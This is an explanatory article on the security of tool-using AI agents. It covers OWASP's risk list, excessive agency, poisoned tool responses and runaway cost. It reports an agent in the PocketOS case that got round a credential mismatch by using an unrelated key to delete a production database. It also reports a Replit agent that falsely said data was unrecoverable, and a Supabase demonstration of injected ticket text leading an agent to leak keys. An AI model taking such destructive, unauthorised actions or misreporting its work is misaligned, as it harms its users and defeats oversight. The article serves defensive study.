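# Single-agent tool-using language models: excessive agency, poisoned tool responses, runaway cost and the controls against them

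## How one model uses tools in a loop, and what can go wrong

A large language model takes in text and produces text. A tool-using agent combines a model with an ordinary program that runs the functions the model selects, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. The program returns each result to the model, which then selects the next function. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops the run. Developers build these agents to book appointments, process returns, write code and maintain computer systems. In a single-agent system, one model selects all the functions.

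A mistake can do more harm when a model has tools. An agent that misreads a request may delete records or send a confidential file to a stranger, while a chatbot would only write a bad paragraph. An agent may also follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a message or document, or keep working and spending money long after it has stopped producing anything useful. Most of the defences are old ideas from computer security. They are built into the program around the model because nobody yet has a reliable way to build a model that resists every attempt to fool it.

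### One cycle, step by step

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a mail assistant whose only purpose is to summarise a person's incoming messages. The entry is part of a ranked list of risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes for people who build software on language models. The assistant needs to read mail, but the ready-made package of mail functions that its developer picked can also send it.

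The model in such a system often runs on a provider's servers. The developer connects it to a harness, a program that sends the model text, executes its requests and returns the results. The text begins with a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, such as "summarise new mail in five lines". Tool descriptions follow, each giving the tool's name, a sentence about what it does, and the arguments it takes. The context is everything the model reads at one step, from the system prompt to the latest result.

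The access key, the credential that the harness or tool uses to log in to the mail server, also belongs outside the context. OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover system prompts and tool descriptions, and keeping credentials out of both, according to an SC Media article produced with the foundation.

Suppose the user asks what came in this morning. The run then goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context (system prompt, tool descriptions, the user's question) and sends it to the model.
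2. The model emits a tool call, a short piece of structured text such as `{"tool": "list_messages", "arguments": {"since": "06:00"}}`.
3. The harness reads that text, checks whether it may run the call, and if so runs it, using the access key.
4. The mail server returns senders and subject lines. The harness adds this tool response to the end of the context.
5. The harness sends the longer context to the model, which now emits a call to read one of the messages. The cycle repeats until the model emits an answer in place of a tool call, or until a stop rule, such as a maximum number of steps, ends the run.

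In pseudocode the whole arrangement fits into a dozen lines:

```
 1  context = system_prompt + tool_descriptions + user_request
 2  while not stop_rule_reached():
 3      output = model(context)
 4      if output is an answer:
 5          return output
 6      call = parse_tool_call(output)
 7      if not permitted(call):
 8          response = "call refused"
 9      else:
10          response = execute(call, access_key)
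11      context = context + output + response
12  return "stopped before finishing"
```

The model appears only on line 3. It produces text, some of which the harness treats as requests, and never contacts the mail server itself. What can happen to the mailbox depends on line 7, where the harness filters calls, and on line 10, where the mail server enforces the key's permissions. If line 7 lets every call through and the key gives full control, the agent can empty the mailbox even if the system prompt forbids it. An instruction such as "never delete mail" is only more text in the context, so it makes a delete call less likely but cannot block one. OWASP therefore tells developers to put authorisation in the systems that receive the requests, rather than rely on the model to judge whether an action is allowed.

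Two features of the loop matter for what follows. The model keeps no memory of its own between one pass and the next, so the harness resends the whole context every time, and each step tends to cost more than the one before. And a refusal on line 8 does not end the run. It goes into the context like any other response, and the model may try a different tool or different arguments. (A careless developer can leave out lines 7 and 8 entirely. The loop still works, which is part of the trouble.)

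### History, and two neighbouring designs

In 2022 researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, short for "reason and act", in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as a search, and reads each result before taking the next step. Harnesses at the time had to extract the action from free text. In 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its programming interface, which let developers supply descriptions of functions and get back a structured call that a program could execute. In 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that lets a tool written once work with many different agents. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to the threats against agents, describes all three as parts of current systems. The protocol made it easy to install other people's tools, with whatever functions their developers thought useful. Each new connection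 also adds outside text to what the model reads, as the security vendor Invicti points out in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

In an agent, the model chooses the next step, whereas a fixed workflow follows a sequence set in code. A workflow for summarising mail, for example, fetches every new message, asks the model to summarise each one, and prints the results. A malicious message can still spoil the summary, but the model's output can't cause the program to send mail. An agent gives up that guarantee in return for flexibility, such as being able to look up an earlier message in a thread when the latest one makes no sense alone. OWASP's guide describes a range from hardcoded sequences, through flows that code constrains to certain transitions, to systems in which every decision depends on the conversation and the model's reasoning.

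In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages, sometimes under a coordinating agent that assigns the work. Each agent runs much the same loop as a single agent, but it also reads other agents' output, so a compromised agent can mislead its peers. A single agent has no peers, but misleading text can still reach it from every other source: its user, its tools, and any long-term store from which the harness retrieves documents or notes.

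### Excessive agency

OWASP defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets an application carry out damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the output go wrong. A model may make a harmful tool call because an attacker planted an instruction, because the user phrased a request badly, or because the model invented a fact. A mail server, for example, receives the same request in each case, so limits on what the agent can do work equally well against all three.

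In OWASP's example, an attacker sends the user a crafted message. When the assistant reads it, the text leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker's address. OWASP attributes the damage to some mixture of excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, and gives a remedy for each.

Excessive functionality means that the agent can call functions its task does not need. For example, the mail assistant can send mail because the package happened to include a send function. A developer may also choose a document tool for reading when the tool can modify and delete documents too, or a team may try out a plugin, adopt a better one and leave the old one connected. A tool meant to run one particular shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) may fail to reject others. OWASP's remedy for the mail assistant is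 a tool that can only read mail. Open-ended tools are best avoided for the same reason. An agent that must write a file should get a file-writing tool rather than a general shell tool, which would let it run any command.

An assistant's permissions depend on its access key. If the developer removes the send function but leaves the assistant with a key that grants full control of the mailbox, a bug or another tool can still use that key to send mail. OWASP recommends logging in through OAuth, a protocol that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without handing over the password, and requesting read-only scope. The mail server then rejects a send request even if the harness lets it through. Similarly, an agent that recommends products needs to read the products table, but its database identity should have no right to insert, update or delete rows, or to read other tables.

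A shared account makes excessive permissions worse. If a mail assistant serves a whole company through one account that can open every mailbox, an employee may be able to get it to read the director's mail. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a person tricks a program into using privileges that the person lacks. The fix is to run each request under the identity of the user who made it, with only that user's access.

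Autonomy is excessive when a high-impact action goes ahead without anyone's confirmation. For the mail assistant, OWASP's remedy is to have the assistant draft each message and the user review it and press "send". This is the only one of the remedies that keeps the sending function, so it suits an assistant that must answer mail as well as summarise it. It also depends most on human attention. A user who approves forty drafts a day will probably stop reading them, and a forwarded attachment looks much like any other.

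The first two remedies are better for an assistant that only summarises, because they don't make it less useful. OWASP joins its remedies with "and/or", but both of these are worth applying because a read-only tool protects against the model's requests, while a read-only key protects against mistakes in the harness and the tool.

### Poisoned tool responses and runaway cost

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that neither its operator nor its user gave. When the text arrives in a tool's response, it is called tool-response poisoning, as with the crafted message in OWASP's example. The attacker sends an email, and when the user later asks for a summary, the harness adds the attacker's text to the context on line 11 of the loop. The program has not malfunctioned, and the calls that follow are correctly formed. Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company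 Sectigo, told ReversingLabs that instructions and data share one channel, the context, and that no equivalent of the parameterised query exists to separate them. Parameterised queries are the standard defence against a similar attack on databases. They send the command and the user's values separately, so the database cannot mistake a value for a command. Soroko argued that without such a separation, each mitigation lowers the probability of an attack but none brings it to zero.

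This is why limiting the agent's powers matters even where the developer also filters incoming text. It is also why a read-only mail assistant is safer, though it can still leak data without a send function, send permission or forbidden tool call. If the program that displays the assistant's summary loads images automatically, a planted instruction can lead the model to write an image link whose address contains a passage from the mailbox. Loading the image then sends that passage to the attacker's server. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 list now covers such automatic fetching under the separate heading of improper output handling.

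Runaway cost is spending by an agent beyond what its operator intended. It can happen without an attacker, as when a tool returns an error and the model keeps emitting the same call for as long as line 2 allows. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, through extended reasoning, repeated calls to the model, queries to outside services, code execution and retries of failed steps. The model provider's charge for tokens, the units of text by which it bills, is therefore only part of the cost. Limiting how many requests a user can make per minute does little to prevent this, since the user may have made just one. Restricting permissions doesn't rule it out either, because an assistant with a read-only tool and a read-only key can still read the same message repeatedly.

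OWASP classes runaway cost as unbounded consumption, a wider category that also includes deliberately overloading a service and querying a model enough to copy it. According to Invicti, OWASP stresses in its 2026 list that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost.

### Where the controls act

Four controls recur in the defence of single agents, and each has its place in the loop.

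- A tool allow-list acts on line 7: the harness refuses every tool that is not on this agent's list.
- A parameter schema also acts on line 7: the harness refuses arguments whose names, types or values break the tool's declared rules.
- A cost cap acts on line 2: the run stops when spending, tokens, steps or time reach a set limit.
- An audit log records the request after line 6 and its execution after line 10, in a place the agent cannot change.

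The allow-list and the schema are simple policy checks, in which code outside the model decides whether a step may proceed. OWASP asks for such a check on every request to a downstream system, following the old security principle of complete mediation. Harnesses can also run checks at other points, such as before the model reads a tool response. The Agent Control Standard, a specification that OWASP took over in 2026, covers controls of this kind.

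A schema offers more protection when the tool is narrow. A tool for reading messages can require a message number and reject everything else. A shell tool takes one argument, a string of text, and every destructive command is a valid string. Replacing open-ended tools with specific ones, as OWASP advises, therefore makes schemas more effective.

OWASP puts logging and rate limits (caps on how many actions an agent may take in a given period) in a separate group of measures, which can limit the damage from excessive agency but will not prevent it. For the mail assistant, it suggests a rate limit on sending. The attacker would still get some mail, but someone watching the log would have a better chance of noticing before all of it was sent.

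### How OWASP ranks these risks

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in early August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth, while prompt injection stayed first. Earlier editions were based only on practitioners' judgement. In the new edition, the practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and a record of real incidents for 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

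Steve Wilson, who founded the list and works for the security company Exabeam, described the incident record to ReversingLabs. The project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers, programs that assigned each report to a risk, and 6,639 reports (86%) had enough detail to sort. The project leaders gave the vote more weight than the record because they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. The record's quarter of the weight was still enough to move an entry when the two differed widely.

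The two risks rose in the ranking on different evidence. Help Net Security reports that votes and incidents both supported the rise of excessive agency, while unbounded consumption rose because practitioners now worry more about exhausted resources and budgets. The second rise is mostly a change of opinion, which may well be sound given how many operations an agent can set off, but it is weak evidence that runaway bills have become common. Even for excessive agency, the record gives a count of incidents and not a rate. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began and that agents had become the norm by 2026, so incidents would have increased even if each agent were no more dangerous than before.

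The weighting matters a lot for prompt injection, which would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the ranking doesn't rule out other reasons for a low count. Victims may not have noticed the attacks or may not have disclosed them, or reporters may have filed them under the damage they caused.

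The 2026 list treats the model as a component inside an application. For models with tools, memory between sessions and downstream effects, the project leaders refer readers to a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP first published in December 2025. A mail assistant that can send email falls under both lists. Invicti notes that the 2026 list's entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption refer explicitly to the agentic list.

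The leaders' main advice is to build the surrounding system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on restriction that tends to follow from this advice. He told ReversingLabs that an agent produces its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that a restricted agent will be worse at finding and repairing its own security gaps. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. In the same article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth argued that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not. Hayes is plainly right about the mail assistant, because a server can refuse to send mail without anyone having predicted the model's output. Maccherone's objection is stronger when a task requires wide powers. An agent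 that repairs production systems may have to delete things, which it could not do with a read-only key.

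## The PocketOS deletion: an agent with more authority than its task

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database on servers rented from Railway, a cloud provider. The agent's task did not require deleting anything and no attacker was involved, which makes this a fairly pure case of excessive agency. PocketOS's founder and Railway both published accounts within days.

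### From a credential mismatch to a lost database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the cloud equivalent of a hard disk. This required an access key, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the key to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service.

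The agent put the key into a shell command that sent one request, `volumeDelete`, to Railway's API. Railway's server accepted the key and deleted the volume that held PocketOS's production database, along with the volume's backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, though some reports imply or give a different date. Crane published his post on Saturday 25 April and wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon". He also mentioned that Railway had promoted its tools for AI agents on 23 April, "the day before our incident". Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also give 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives Friday 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue'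 AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), calls the Sunday the day after the incident, which would put it on Saturday.

The length of the outage is not entirely clear. Farrant (2026), in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology*, put it at more than 30 hours. Crane's own post says that 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records. On the Saturday morning, people had arrived to collect cars and the rental companies could not find their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

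Railway then recovered the missing three months of data, so early reports that PocketOS had lost it for good are out of date. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces an announcement from him dated Monday 27 April. Time zones may explain the difference. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Cooper was presumably counting from a later conversation, because Crane had already reached him on X within ten minutes of the deletion and received a startled reply.

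### What Crane, Railway and Cursor said

Crane blamed both of his suppliers. He wrote that Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive commands had failed. Railway, he said, let a single request destroy a volume without confirmation, kept backups on the volume they were meant to protect, and issued keys with unrestricted permissions. Anticipating the objection that he should have bought a better model, he stressed that he had been running Anthropic's flagship model with explicit safety rules in the project's configuration.

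Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded on 28 April in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He accepted that the API had deleted the volume immediately and with no way to undo it, whereas a deletion in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. He disagreed with Crane about the backups. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab said the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The recovery supports his main point, that the data still existed, but this was of little use to Crane on the Saturday because Railway could not yet confirm it.

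Cursor appears to have made no public statement in the first days, and Tom's Hardware, reporting after the recovery, had seen none from Cursor or Anthropic. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, a documentation page online in May 2026, terminal commands need the user's approval by default, though users can switch on automatic approval. It is unclear why this safeguard did not prevent the deletion. Crane does not give his settings in the post. He may have relaxed them, someone may have approved the command without reading it, or the approval feature may have failed. The last explanation is plausible, because Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict what the agent could do.

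### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The model replied with several paragraphs in the first person, saying it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane called this a confession, and most headlines did too.

The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it acted. When Crane questioned it, its context would have contained, at best, the task, the rules, the earlier commands and their results, and an angry user's question. A model can write a convincing apology from that material even if the reasons it gives played no part in producing the delete command. Live Science adds that earlier studies have found agents to be sycophantic, meaning they produce what will please the user, and a question like Crane's invites an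 apology. If he had asked why deleting the volume was the right decision, he might well have received an equally fluent defence.

The software company ServiceNow later interviewed Crane on camera. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* recounts that the interviewer asked whether the model's explanation came from the original session or a new one. This matters because in a new session the model would have had no record of the events except what Crane gave it, and when it wrote "I", it would have been describing commands that an earlier run had issued.

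The text also quotes a rule that, read literally, did not cover the deletion. The model quoted a ban on "destructive/irreversible git commands", but the deletion was a web request to Railway, and git is a program developers use to track versions of their code. A sensible employee would still have understood that the rule's intent covered the deletion. "Every principle" sounds more like remorse than the result of checking each rule. However, ServiceNow's interviewer, who saw the rules file on Crane's screen, describes the ban more broadly, as one on destructive commands.

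Better evidence supports some of the confession. Crane showed ServiceNow the rules file and the session log, and Railway confirms that it received an authenticated request. The claim about staging has no such support. It is a plausible guess that would explain why an agent working in staging deleted a production disk. Abdelwahab also wrote that the agent had judged deletion a reasonable step, but Railway's servers received only the request, so his account of the motive probably comes from Crane's post and should not count as a second source.

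### A domain key that could delete a disk

Least privilege is the rule that a credential should carry only the permissions its purpose requires. The key in the file broke this rule because it was meant for managing domains but could also delete volumes. Crane wrote that he did not know this, that Railway gave no warning when he created the key, and that he would never have stored it had he known.

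Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower key was available. Crane claimed that every Railway key is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers keys for an account, a workspace or a project, and that a project key can be limited to a single environment. Programs acting for a user can also log in through OAuth with finer permissions. The key in this incident had the broadest scope, the whole account, and Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating keys did not make the right choice obvious.

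Both may be partly right. The account, workspace and project keys differ in where they work, but Abdelwahab does not describe any of them as limiting what a program can do there. A key confined to staging would have prevented this deletion. But a key for managing customer-facing domains presumably has to work in production, and a project key for production might have deleted the same volume. To be safe, PocketOS needed a key limited to domain operations. Crane's demand that keys be restricted by operation, as well as by environment and resource, is therefore reasonable even if Railway's narrower scopes existed all along.

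Keeping the key away from the agent would also have worked. ServiceNow notes that the key was not in a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials and releases them only to approved users or software. Cursor lets users list files that the agent may not read. Since 1 October 2026, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*, it has also offered a setting that asks the user before the agent reads anything outside the project's folder. That setting is not the default, and it would not have helped if the key was inside the folder, as forgotten keys often are. Hiding files also requires someone to remember which ones contain keys. A key with narrow permissions is safer because an agent that finds it can do little harm with it.

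### A shell that could reach any server

The agent could do harm with the key in its context only because it had a shell, which let it send the key elsewhere. A tool allow-list alone would not have prevented the deletion. An allow-list for a coding agent would normally permit file editing, code search and the shell, and the last step before the deletion was a shell call, so the harness would have allowed it. A parameter schema would also have accepted the command, because it was a valid string.

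Cursor also has a finer-grained control, an allow-list of individual commands. Its documentation calls the list a best effort and warns that bypasses are possible. According to Cursor's online documentation in May 2026, commands on the list run immediately and outside the sandbox, which restricts a command's access to files and the network. The agent sent its request with curl, a common program for exchanging data with web servers. A developer who had added curl to the list for convenience would have removed the only barrier that applied to it.

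Leaving the shell off the agent's tool list would have stopped the deletion, but a coding agent without a shell can't run the tests on its own code. Restricting the shell's network access is less limiting. Cursor's sandbox now blocks network access by default except to a list of common software download sites. Railway's API is not on that list, so a sandboxed curl command to it would have failed. The agent could then have retried outside the sandbox. In the mode Cursor has recommended since 29 May 2026, a small language model acting as a classifier reviews such retries, but Cursor warns that it can allow calls the user would have blocked.

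Another answer is to replace the open request with specific tools. Railway runs a Model Context Protocol server that gives agents a fixed set of operations and short-lived credentials for projects the user picks at login. Even with these tools available, an agent with a shell and a stray key could call Railway's API directly, as PocketOS's agent did with a key from a file. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent connected through the server cannot go rogue is therefore too strong.

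### A deletion with no second step

Railway's API required only a valid key. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. The confirmation has to happen outside the API request, because an agent could fill in an extra field with "confirm" or the volume's name as easily as it filled in the rest. A confirmation sent to Crane's phone would have stopped the deletion, assuming he read it.

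Railway chose a delay instead. Its API now holds every deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it, and also delays deleting the backups. This wouldn't have stopped the agent's request, but it would have made the damage easy to reverse. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment programs have long relied on the API to carry out their requests, and a delay is more practical for them because no person is present to answer a prompt. The delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes because his whole product had stopped working, but a company might not miss a rarely used archive for weeks.

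The agent made the deletion with a single cheap request, so a cost cap would not have prevented it, and an audit log would only have recorded it.

### Replit, and the difference between an instruction and a limit

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building and hosting software with a model's help, deleted a production database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin had told the agent not to touch anything because of a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the system. After the deletion, the agent's output stated that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible and that the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

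That false statement is relevant to the PocketOS confession because in both cases a user asked a model about damage its own commands had caused and got a fluent answer that sounded candid. Lemkin was able to test his answer by pressing a button, and it was wrong, but Crane had no comparable way to test an answer about motives. A user in either position would do better to consult the logs and the hosting company, and to ignore the agent's account of what can be recovered until someone has tried to recover it.

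The freeze was only an instruction in the context, and no program outside the model enforced it. One can tell an instruction from an enforced limit by asking what happens after the model emits the forbidden call. Under Lemkin's freeze, the call deletes the database, whereas the server would have returned an error if the agent's database login had been read-only during the freeze.

Crane reached the same conclusion about his own rules, writing that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement belongs in the API, the keys and the code that handles deletions. His rules were longer and more emphatic than Lemkin's (one was in capitals and included a swear word), and they failed in the same way.

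Some controls fall in between. Cursor lets a user write a plain-English rule, such as requiring approval for every command that changes a certain cloud service, and passes it to the classifier. The harness enforces the classifier's verdict, except that Cursor asks the user to decide if the agent persists with a blocked action. The classifier is itself a model reading an instruction, so it can misread the rule. This is still better than relying on the agent's model alone, because the classifier has only one job and did not choose the command.

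Replit responded with an enforced limit. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production databases, so that an agent building a new feature would work on a copy and a mistake would destroy only test data.

PocketOS lost its production database even though it already had a separate staging environment. Railway's environments are meant to keep an action in one from affecting another, but an account-wide key works in all of them. The credentials therefore have to be separate too. An agent that works in staging should run on a machine that holds only staging keys, so that it can't find any others. This is tedious for a small company to arrange, and a developer who works on both environments from one laptop will tend to undo the separation.

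### Is this just bad access management?

Many security specialists saw nothing new in the PocketOS case. *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, blames human design choices, including overprivileged access and fragile backups, and rejects the idea of rogue AI behaviour. George Gerchow, a member of the firm's faculty, found the deletion less frightening than the fact that the agent held production credentials that authorised it. One commenter quoted by ServiceNow complained that the industry was ignoring 50 years of software development principles. On this view, a careless employee or a faulty script could have done the same damage with the same key, and the remedy is standard security practice.

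But an agent uses a badly managed key in ways that people and scripts mostly don't. The key had caused no trouble while it sat in its file. A script would have stopped at the credential mismatch with an error message. A human developer might have searched for another key, but would probably have hesitated before using one meant for domains to delete a disk. The agent treated the mismatch as an obstacle and looked for a way round it, although the mismatch was, in effect, an access control. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article published by Cursor, acknowledge that agents on a developer's machine often run near credentials and have access to production systems. An agent that looks for a way round a control there will usually find one.

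I think the critics are right about the fix, because every measure that would have stopped the deletion is an old one. They are less convincing when they imply that nothing has changed. Companies tolerate many keys with excessive permissions because they assume nobody will come across them or think of misusing them, and agents make that assumption much less safe. Agents also make partial fixes less reliable, since an agent that is refused may look for another route. A company that blocks one path to deletion therefore has to consider what else the agent could try.

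ServiceNow goes further than the critics and argues that only the architecture around the model failed, not the model itself. This conclusion suits ServiceNow, which sells software for governing agents. But the agent carried out a deletion nobody had asked for, which is a failure of the model by any ordinary standard, even if the systems around it should have contained the damage.

### How often this happens

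Nobody has published a reliable rate for such incidents. Within days of the Replit deletion, Vanlightly came across a second case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files. Crane lists several earlier complaints about Cursor, including one about a user who lost a dissertation and an operating system after asking the agent to find duplicate articles. He wrote the list during a dispute with Cursor, after contacting lawyers, and some of it comes from user forums.

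The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists the PocketOS case as incident 1469. That number counts AI harms of every kind, so it is little guide to how common deletions are. Like the incident record behind OWASP's ranking, the database cannot be used to calculate a rate, and it misses unreported incidents. Crane's post drew millions of readers, but a developer who restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone.

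ServiceNow reports nearly 100 million downloads of the Model Context Protocol and more than 17,000 registered servers. It also mentions "multiple incidents" of destructive actions in recent months but doesn't count them. Even if the download figures are accurate, they indicate only how many connections developers may be making between agents and other systems. They suggest that opportunities for such accidents are growing fast, but how often those opportunities lead to a lost database is still unknown. The recorded cases show only that the problem is not confined to one product or model.

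## The Supabase demonstration: instructions hidden in a tool's response

The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker, but in the summer of 2025 researchers at General Analysis showed what an outside attacker could do with an agent that has similarly broad access. They attacked a test database built on Supabase, a service that developers use to store their applications' data. Supabase stated in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported losing data this way. The danger was already known when the researchers ran their test. In April, Microsoft had published *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025), which advises developers who connect tools through the Model Context Protocol.

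### From a support ticket to a private table

The application in the demonstration stores customers' support tickets in the same database as a private table of access keys. Row-level security rules in the database determine which rows each user may read or change. A developer connects Cursor, the coding agent from the PocketOS case, to the database through Supabase's Model Context Protocol server. The agent can then run commands in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It runs them as `service_role`, an identity exempt from the row-level rules.

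Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the researchers' account of the attack, which goes like this:

1. A stranger files a support ticket whose text contains instructions for a coding agent. The stranger may write to this ticket and read the replies, but has no access to the private table.
2. The developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent queries the tickets, and the tool response brings the stranger's text into the context.
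4. The model emits a query for the private table. The database runs it, because `service_role` may read everything.
5. The model emits a command that adds the table's contents to the ticket as a new message.
6. The stranger opens the ticket and reads the keys.

This is the confused deputy problem again, but here the person misusing the agent's privileges is not one of its users and only needs to write somewhere the agent will later read.

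The developer might have caught the attack at the approval step. Supabase notes that most programs like Cursor ask for approval before each tool call, but warns that users tire of approving calls and that part of a call may be off screen. A developer who has just asked for tickets expects to see a database query, so they would have to read the SQL closely enough to see that it named a different table.

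### How one response changes the next call

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, give a compact notation for this. The agent issues a call Cₜ at step t and receives a response Oₜ. The model M produces the next call from the user's task T and all the calls and responses so far. If an attacker has planted instructions in the latest response, Oₜ becomes O′ₜ:

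```
normal:    Cₜ₊₁  = M(T, (C₁, O₁), ..., (Cₜ, Oₜ))
poisoned:  C′ₜ₊₁ = M(T, (C₁, O₁), ..., (Cₜ, O′ₜ))
```

The user's task is the same on both lines, and so are the agent's earlier actions. In the demonstration, C₁ is the query for tickets and O′₁ is the response containing the stranger's text. C′₂ then reads the private table. The response to that call is accurate and untampered with. The next call, C′₃, still follows the stranger's instructions because O′₁ remains in the context. A filter that inspected only the response to C′₂ would find nothing suspicious.

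The attack works because instructions and data share one channel, and a label marking a ticket as data travels in it too. Supabase tried such labels. It wrapped query results in warnings against following any commands inside them, and tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. (How much such measures reduce it is a matter for experiments, which the next section takes up.)

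Yu and colleagues observe that tools often return more than an agent needs, and that the needed part usually has a predictable format, such as a date or an email address. A harness could remove the planted text by keeping only the ticket numbers and dates. But a developer who wants to know what customers are complaining about needs the body of each ticket, where any sentence is valid, so a format check can't exclude the planted text. Yu and colleagues have to treat long passages of text, such as an email awaiting a summary, as a special case for the same reason.

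### The conditions, and what removing each would have done

Willison calls the general pattern a "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads text that may be malicious, and can send data out. He notes that most attacks of this kind require a user to connect several tool servers that together supply all three, but Supabase's server could supply them alone. In the demonstration, a key that bypassed the per-user rules gave the agent access to the private data.

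Preventing an agent from reading tickets would protect it from instructions hidden in them, but the agent could then no longer report on them. A better approach is to split the work between two models, as in CaMeL, where a quarantined model handles untrusted data and a privileged model controls what happens next. Supabase recommends CaMeL to companies that run the whole system themselves, so it is little help to someone using Cursor unmodified.

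Supabase's main advice is to protect private data by connecting agents only to development copies or anonymised records. The attack would still run to completion, but the stolen keys would be worthless. The people who most need this advice are the least likely to follow it. Supabase concedes in the same article that many people who build software by prompting a model have no separate copy and work directly on the live database.

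A read-only database connection would have stopped the model from copying the keys into the ticket, because adding a message is a write. Supabase's setup instructions already recommended read-only mode when Willison wrote, though he wanted them to be much more explicit about injection. Read-only mode would still have allowed the query for the private table, which would have put the keys in the model's context. They could then have leaked by another route, such as a web request from Cursor's shell. Supabase says that injection remains its main concern in read-only mode.

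Supabase and General Analysis describe the effect of the access key differently. Supabase denies that its server bypasses row-level security and says the database continues to enforce it, but adds that the server may run with higher privileges, "as was this case". General Analysis wrote that `service_role` bypasses all the row-level rules. The two accounts are compatible because the database applies the rules to every identity except the exempt ones. The agent had an exempt identity, so the rules did not restrict its access to customer data.

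If the key had been limited to the support tables, the query for the private table would have failed. OWASP's remedy of running each request under the identity of the user who made it would have helped less, because the user here is a developer who may be entitled to read every table. If a key limited to the support tables also allowed writing, a planted instruction could still make the agent copy other customers' tickets into the stranger's ticket. For an agent that only lists tickets, the obvious choice is a key that can only read the support tables.

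Supabase announced plans for keys with permissions for particular tools and data, and for a "production mode" that would block riskier behaviour on live projects. It now tells developers in its documentation never to connect the server to production data. The server can also ask for confirmation before running destructive SQL, but Supabase calls this "a guardrail, not a guarantee" because some programs can answer the prompt automatically. The prompt might not have appeared in this attack, since one of the two harmful commands reads a table, the other adds a message, and neither deletes anything.

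### Poisoned descriptions and false facts

A malicious supplier can also plant instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before it makes any call. In that case the attacker controls the tool, whereas Supabase's tool was not malicious and only returned text that a stranger had written.

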